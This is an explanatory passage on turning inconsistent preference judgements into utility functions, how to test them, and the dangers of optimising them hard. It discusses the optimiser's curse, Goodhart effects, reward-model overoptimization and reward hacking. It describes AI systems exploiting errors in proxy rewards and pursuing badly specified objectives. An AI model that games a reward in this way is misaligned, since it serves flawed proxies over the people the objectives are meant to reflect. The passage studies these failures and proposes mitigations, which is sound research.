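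A researcher can easily detect a utility function that reverses the judge's preferences by checking it against held-out pairs. This check can't detect a bias, because a judge who overrates Q will overrate it in the held-out answers too. It also doesn't show that the judge will choose the same way when the choice matters. To test that, the researcher has to offer real options some weeks later and record which ones the judge takes.

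If the target is an external fact, the researcher can include items whose size is already known. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew every real difference. The same difference changed one person's log-odds six times as much as another's. A gap of 1 between two scores can therefore correspond to quite different real differences for different judges. Averaging judges' scores without adjusting for this gives more influence to those who respond most strongly.

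Xing also found that people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference. Xing suggests that recording response times could help to separate pairs that are close in value from pairs whose difference is hard to see. The suggestion is less convincing for hidden flaws, because a misleading response gives people no reason to answer faster if they haven't noticed that it is misleading.

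Most preferences have no known size, but a researcher can include pairs that ought to be equal. In the example of the ten proposals, the judge could receive a second copy of Q without the author's name. If the judge values the named version at 3 times the anonymous one, the difference reveals the bias. The two copies should be far apart in the questionnaire so that the judge doesn't recognise them. This method finds only the biases that the researcher thought to test.

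| Fault in the utility function | Consistency check | Held-out pairs | Items of known or equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reverses the judge's preferences | Misses it | Reveal it | Reveal it if the judge is mostly right |
| It overrates options with a certain feature | Misses it | Miss it | Reveal it if some items have the feature |
| It is based on very noisy answers | Reveals the noise | Reveal it | Reveal it |

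If the target is the judge's considered preferences, the judge has to see what the function implies. A list of scores is hard to assess, so the judge should instead see which option comes first and a few implications for pairs they never compared. The judge can then choose between this ranking and one from another repair, without knowing which is which. The choices should also include a decoy, such as the same ranking with several pairs swapped. If judges endorse the decoy as often as the real ranking, their endorsement is weak evidence for the real one. The travellers to Gatwick, who spread their choices almost evenly over three rankings, show that this can happen. Reflection can also preserve a bias. The judge who knows Q's author may endorse a ranking with Q near the top until someone points out the anonymous copy.

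Testing against observed outcomes is the hardest test to arrange, because people usually see the result of only one option. A patient who chooses surgery doesn't find out what radiotherapy would have done. If there are many similar decisions, a researcher can take the cases where two repairs recommend different options, choose at random which repair to follow in each, and compare the results. Cases where the repairs agree can't be used to tell which is better. The researcher must decide beforehand which outcome counts, since one repair might lead to longer lives and the other to better speech.

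### Preferences that people construct when asked

All these tests assume that the judge has preferences that the questions reveal. Many psychologists think that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them, and that the question influences the result. The classic evidence is a pair of bets from a 1971 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, which Arkes and colleagues describe:

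| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 35/36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Risky | 11/36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people chose to play the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. This may be because naming a price draws attention to the prizes, whereas choosing draws attention to the chances. A utility function fitted to the choices would rank the safe bet higher, and one fitted to the prices would rank the risky bet higher. Each could be consistent and predict new answers of the same kind well, so we can't use held-out pairs to determine which one is correct.

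Not every change of this kind means that a preference is constructed. Arkes and colleagues adapt an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest declines the last apple in a basket but would take one if there were two. The guest seems to change their mind about whether an apple is better than nothing, but their preferences are stable once we treat taking the last apple, which is rude, as a different option from taking one of two. A researcher should look for a missing detail like this before concluding that the judge had no preference. Such a detail is hard to find for the two bets, since the prizes and chances are the same in both questions.

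If a preference is constructed, the distinction between error and bias becomes less clear. In the calculation with ten proposals, we assumed that each had a true score and that the judge's bias added to it. If no score exists before the question is asked, we can't say whether pricing overrates the risky bet or choosing underrates it. Random error still makes sense, because we can ask the same question again and see how much the answers vary. Repair can remove that variation and give a good estimate of how the person answers that kind of question.

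"Correct" can still have a meaning if the researcher specifies one. It could mean what the judge would choose under set conditions, such as after a week, with full information and all the options side by side. Or the researcher could keep only the preferences that stay the same under every reasonable way of asking, much as Bernheim and Rangel keep only choices that no other choice contradicts. The two bets would then remain unranked, but a $16 prize would still rank above a $4 prize at the same odds. A researcher could also ask people afterwards how satisfied they are, although their answers may also depend on the wording.

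These definitions can favour different options, so choosing one after seeing the results would let the researcher declare almost any repair correct. It is better to choose the definition before collecting the judgements and to state it with the result. Others can check the claim that "people choose the safe bet when they see both bets together", but "the safe bet is better" goes beyond what the choices can support.

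## Acting on a repaired utility function that may be wrong

One might worry that acting on a consistent but wrong utility function is more dangerous than acting on the inconsistent judgements behind it. Circular judgements can also lead to bad choices, but they favour each option some of the time, whereas a utility function favours the same option every time.

### What repair does to the stakes

Suppose A is really worth 10, B 5 and C 0, and someone has to choose between two of the three, with every pair equally likely. The judge in the running example takes A from the first pair, B from the second and C from the third, for an average of 5. Least squares ranks C first, B second and A last. Anyone who follows it gets 5, 0 and 0 from the same pairs, an average of 1.7, and gets 0 whenever all three options are available. If the true values are the other way round, least squares does very well:

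| True values of A, B and C | Judge, random pairs | Least squares, random pairs | Least squares, all three available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 5 | 8.3 | 10 |

The judge gets 5 either way because a cycle selects each option from one pair, so the result is always the average of the three values. Least squares selects its first option from two pairs and its second from one. If its order were unrelated to the true values, with every assignment of 10, 5 and 0 to the options equally likely, it would also average 5. The repair would then have widened the range of possible results without changing the average.

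Most judges' answers contain some information, however, and repair then raises the average too. Suppose we again treat 2, 4 and 16 as the odds that each answer is correct, with all six orders equally likely beforehand. C is then worth 6.4 on average, B 6.3 and A 2.2. Choosing by the least-squares utilities yields about 6.4, whether the choice is from random pairs or the full set, compared with 5 for the unrepaired judge. If the odds are right, the repair is a good bet, although there is still about a 10% chance that C is the worst of the three.

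The judge's steady 5 also depends on the pairs arriving at random. Suppose someone offers two options and then lets the judge exchange the chosen one for the third. Offered A and B, the judge takes A and then exchanges it for C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B. The judge always ends up with the third option, so someone who saves the worst option for last can leave the judge with 0 every time, without charging the fees of a money pump. A person who follows a utility function can't be steered in this way, but may still choose the worst option if the function is wrong.

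### How selection favours overestimates

When there are many options, the highest score tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who take value estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. For example, if three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

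Now suppose the true values also follow a standard normal distribution, independently of the errors. Since true values and errors vary equally, half of any estimate is real on average:

expected true value = estimate × (variance of true values)/(variance of true values + variance of errors) = estimate/2

Among 100 options, the highest estimate averages 3.5, but the true value of that option averages only 1.8. If these scores are base-2 logarithms, the top score typically overstates the option's value by a factor of about 3.4, which matters to someone who divides money in proportion to value.

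*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes this disappointment from the loss caused by choosing the wrong option. The best of the 100 options has a true value of 2.5 on average, so choosing by estimate loses 0.7 compared with perfect knowledge. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which here means halving them all. That removes the disappointment but leaves the order of the options unchanged, so the 0.7 is still lost.

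The adjustment can change the ranking if some scores are less reliable than others. Least squares ranked option D above A, B and C based on one unchecked answer, so D's score should shrink more than that of an option with several comparisons.

Repair reduces the optimiser's curse when the errors are random. If averaging over many comparisons reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.2, the highest-scoring of 100 options is worth 2.3 on average instead of 1.8. Repair does not remove a bias that favours certain options, and a search for the highest score will tend to find those options.

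### When harder search does harm

With normally distributed errors, searching more options always helps, although the disappointment also grows. Other errors can make a longer search worse than a short one. Suppose a second utility function gives every option its exact value, except that one in 1,000 has a flaw that the judge never notices and that adds a random amount between 10 and 1,000 to its score.

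| Options searched | Normal errors: winner's estimate | Normal errors: winner's true value | Rare flaws: winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

For up to 100 options, the function with rare flaws gives better results than the one with normal errors. Among 1,000 options, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the flaw, and a flawed option always ranks first. Among 10,000, a flawed option is almost certain to win, although it is worth no more on average than an option picked at random. Held-out pairs would probably not reveal the problem, since 21 random pairs have only about a 4% chance of including a flawed option. On those pairs, the function with rare flaws would instead look better than the one with normal errors.

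Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat an estimate as the true value plus an independent error, keep only options whose estimates exceed a threshold, and raise the threshold without limit.

Whether it helps to select only the options with the highest estimated utility depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed and extreme true values are sufficiently rarer, an enormous estimate is more likely to come from an enormous error than from a very good option. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options then eventually returns to the average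 for all options, which is no better than choosing at random. If extreme errors are rare enough, the average true value keeps rising as selection becomes stricter, provided true values have no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores that two reward models gave to tens of thousands of random or generated texts, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. When they searched for texts to which one of the models would give extreme scores, they found only modest scores. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the evidence is indirect because the tests measured the scores rather than the errors in them. Kwa and colleagues' more optimistic result also requires errors to be independent of true value, and they say that real errors probably are not.

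Search can also lead to options unlike any the judge compared. Suppose a judge compares jobs of 30 to 40 hours a week and prefers the longer ones because they pay more. A utility function that increases with hours fits these answers well, but it could rank a 100-hour job first. The judge's answers would be accurate and free of cycles, and the mistake would appear only when someone searched beyond the original list.

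### Catastrophe from a fixed objective

In the running example, a utility function unrelated to the true values did no worse on average than the judge. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe conditions in which it would do much worse. They consider a very capable AI system that can bring about outcomes that random behaviour would almost never produce, and assume that most of these outcomes are bad. A robot with random settings falls over, but a highly capable robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. The running example has only three ordinary options and no such outcomes, so repair could increase the possible gains and losses without lowering the average.

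They also calculate how much information about people's preferences a safe objective would need. Let v be the average performance we require, on a scale where 1 is the best possible, and let w be a figure slightly above what the system would achieve by pursuing an unrelated goal. Let p be the greatest chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for, averaged over the situations it might face. Then

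bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))]

If v is 0.5, w is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A pairwise judgement that says only which option is better supplies at most one bit, so a safe objective would require at least 2.3 million judgements, even if all of them were correct and contained no cycles.

The calculation assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. That is a strong assumption, since utility functions are useful largely for predicting people's preferences about one option from their preferences about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues also analyse groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the number of bits could remain enormous. The number depends on how many separate groups there are and how hard each one is to reach, and nobody has measured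 either for a real system.

Their other main result is that a moderate amount of optimisation can do better than none. Under mild conditions, optimising even an objective that carries very little information about people's preferences can improve on the best uninformed behaviour, if the system stays close enough to that behaviour. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof shows that a suitable objective and a suitable limit on how far the system moves exist, but not how to find them.

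### Experiments with reward models

The classic experiments are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" models on these labels, optimised a language model's responses against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

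They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy's favourite is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it writes responses with higher proxy scores. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score continued to climb. The curves fitted these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

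reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The distance d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and optimised behaviour, and α and β depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks when d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

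Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than none. The optimiser's curse with normally distributed errors could not explain why gold scores fell, because under it they would have kept rising with proxy scores. Gao and colleagues suspect that optimisation produced responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers in the training data tended to be better, a proxy might keep rewarding length after extra length stopped improving quality.

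Rafailov and colleagues later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with another language model's verdicts in place of gold scores. Correcting for response length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

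Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for how much more optimisation additional comparisons allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the true scores are independent and normally distributed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that the optimiser may use. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further search brings little or no benefit. The logarithm makes progress slow. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

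The test of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached with each amount of data followed the predicted curve closely, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels were noise-free. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

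Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which someone using real human judgements would not have. Their theory also gives only a rough stopping point. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, and the theoretical limits put the useful number of candidates between the square root of M and M, ignoring constant factors, where M is the number of comparisons. With a million comparisons, that could mean anywhere from a thousand to a million candidates.

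None of these experiments isolates the effect of repairing cycles. Gao and colleagues' gold model had no cyclic preferences, so there was nothing to repair. Aouad and colleagues put each response in only one pair, so the judgements could not form a cycle even with added noise. The harm came from inaccurate proxies and occurred even when the judge was perfectly consistent. Testing repair itself would require starting with cyclic judgements, optimising equally hard against a repaired utility function and against a preference model that keeps the cycles, and comparing the results with an outside target.

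The example based on Xing's comes closest to being evidence against repair, because the Bradley-Terry fit overturned a majority that was right. That loss required no search. But the majorities contained no cycle, so the example shows a risk of one way of fitting scores, not of consistency.

### Scattered and systematic failures

Inconsistent behaviour can do damage even when nobody exploits it. A system that controls machinery can cause an accident with one erratic action, however sensible its average action is. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated how much of AI systems' error is of this kind. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

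error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the system's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "incoherence". They measure it across repeated attempts at one task, so a system could be incoherent in their sense without having circular preferences.

Hägele and colleagues tested models released in 2025 on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Bigger models were less incoherent on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones. The researchers therefore expect future failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

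This is a good reason not to treat inconsistency as a safety feature. However, most of the tasks had a known correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues did not think the models' training objectives were seriously wrong for those tasks. They say that if an objective is badly specified, bias could come to dominate as systems improve, because a more capable system would carry out the wrong objective more reliably. A biased repaired utility function is a badly specified objective in this sense.

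Their experiment on averaging shows what repair can do about each type of error. They collected 320 answers to each science question from one model and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. Suppose squared bias and variance are both 1. Averaging ten answers reduces the total error from 2 to 1.1, but the share due to bias rises from 50% to 91%. The average is therefore safer than a single answer if scattered mistakes cause most of the harm, but it offers little protection if the harm comes from repeating the same mistake many times.

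People can also inspect an explicit utility function before they act on it, an advantage that circular answers lack. Someone who knows that C is worthless will notice it at the top of the least-squares ranking and can correct the score or go back to the answers that produced it. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually change an objective to rule out a failure they know about, but argue that there may be too many possible failures to find in advance. Inspection is easiest for a short list of jobs or research proposals, but nobody can read the scores a reward model would give to every possible response.

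### Acting only where repair policies agree

A researcher can run several repair policies and act only on the conclusions they all share. In the running example, least squares, Kemeny's rule and Ranked Pairs disagree about B and C, but all three put A last. Discarding the most extreme answer gives the order A, B, C, so if we add that policy, the four no longer agree about any pair. The researcher should therefore choose the policies, and decide what to do if they disagree, before seeing any results.

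When those policies agree on a conclusion, it doesn't depend on which of them is chosen, but it may still be wrong because they all use the same answers. If A is really worth 10, for example, the first three policies all reject the best option. Hägele and colleagues found the same limit when they averaged one model's answers.

Utility functions from different judges give better protection, provided the judges make different mistakes. In the earlier example of 10,000 options, one in 1,000 had an unnoticed flaw. If two judges overlook flaws independently and we give each option the lower of its two scores, an option is overrated only when both judges overlook a flaw in it, which happens for about one option in a million. The winner's true value then rises from about 0 to about 3.8. If both judges overlook the same flaws, it stays at about 0.

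Researchers have tried similar methods on reward models. Aouad and colleagues cite work from 2023 to 2025 in which combining several reward models, or lowering uncertain scores, reduced over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues say in the title of one of those papers that such combinations "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", the exploitation of errors in a reward model. We would expect this partial improvement if the models share some of their errors.

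### Limiting the search

Searching fewer options makes it less likely that the top-scoring one has a rare flaw. In the example with rare flaws, searching about 100 options was far better than searching 10,000, but the researcher would have to know how common the flaws are to find the best stopping point. Choosing at random from the top tenth of the scores requires less knowledge of how common they are. Among 10,000 options, about ten have the flaw and 1,000 are in the top tenth, so the choice is flawed only 1% of the time and is worth about 1.7 on average. The drawback is that if the function had no flaws, choosing its top option would have yielded about 3.9.

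In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising a language model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the gold score for the same amount of change, although they thought this result might depend on the training settings.

Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting divergence can fail if the scores are heavy-tailed. A model can then achieve an extremely high average score while behaving almost exactly like the original, by occasionally producing a hugely overrated response. They point out that capping the reward prevents this. A researcher could do the same with a utility function by treating all scores above some level as equal, which removes the incentive to search for options with implausibly high scores.

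### Reporting the cyclic part

Reporting the cyclic part beside the scores lets readers judge how far to trust a narrow lead. In the running example, least squares puts C above B by 0.33, but every answer has a cyclic part of 2.33, seven times as large. Readers who saw both numbers would hesitate to base a high-stakes choice on C's lead, which would look clear from the scores alone.

The cyclic part of the judgements does not measure bias, so a small one is never a reason to search harder for options that the utility function scores highly. Gao and colleagues trained a proxy on perfectly consistent labels, and it was still unsafe to optimise without limit.

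### Returning to the judge

If the top option changes with the repair policy, asking the judge again may help far more than refining the calculation. In the running example, least squares picks C and Kemeny's rule picks B. With the odds used earlier, each option is worth a little over 6 on average. Someone who knew for certain which of the two was better could choose it and get 9.6 on average. A real judge can't provide certainty, but a fairly reliable answer would still be valuable.

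Giving the judge more time may help more than collecting more answers. In Xing's model, the number of answers needed to tell which of two options is better is inversely proportional to the square of the attention the judge gives to the difference, so doubling that attention helps about as much as collecting four times as many answers. For B and C, this could mean giving the judge an hour with full descriptions of both options instead of repeating the original question.

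The judge should also judge the winner of any large search again before anyone acts on it, even if every policy agrees. The search selects options partly for their errors, so the winner's original score is too high on average. A fresh judgement with independent errors avoids this bias. In the example with 100 options and normally distributed errors, the winner's original estimate averages 3.5, while a new estimate would average 1.8, its true average value. The judge may overlook the same flaw again, so someone else should examine the winner too.

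Fresh judgements can also keep a search from drifting far beyond the options people have compared. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of pausing reinforcement learning to collect new comparisons and train a new proxy. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up, dividing the search into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd log k. They did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short. Marklund and colleagues likewise suggest that AI systems should keep learning people's preferences while they operate, instead of pursuing an objective fixed at the start.
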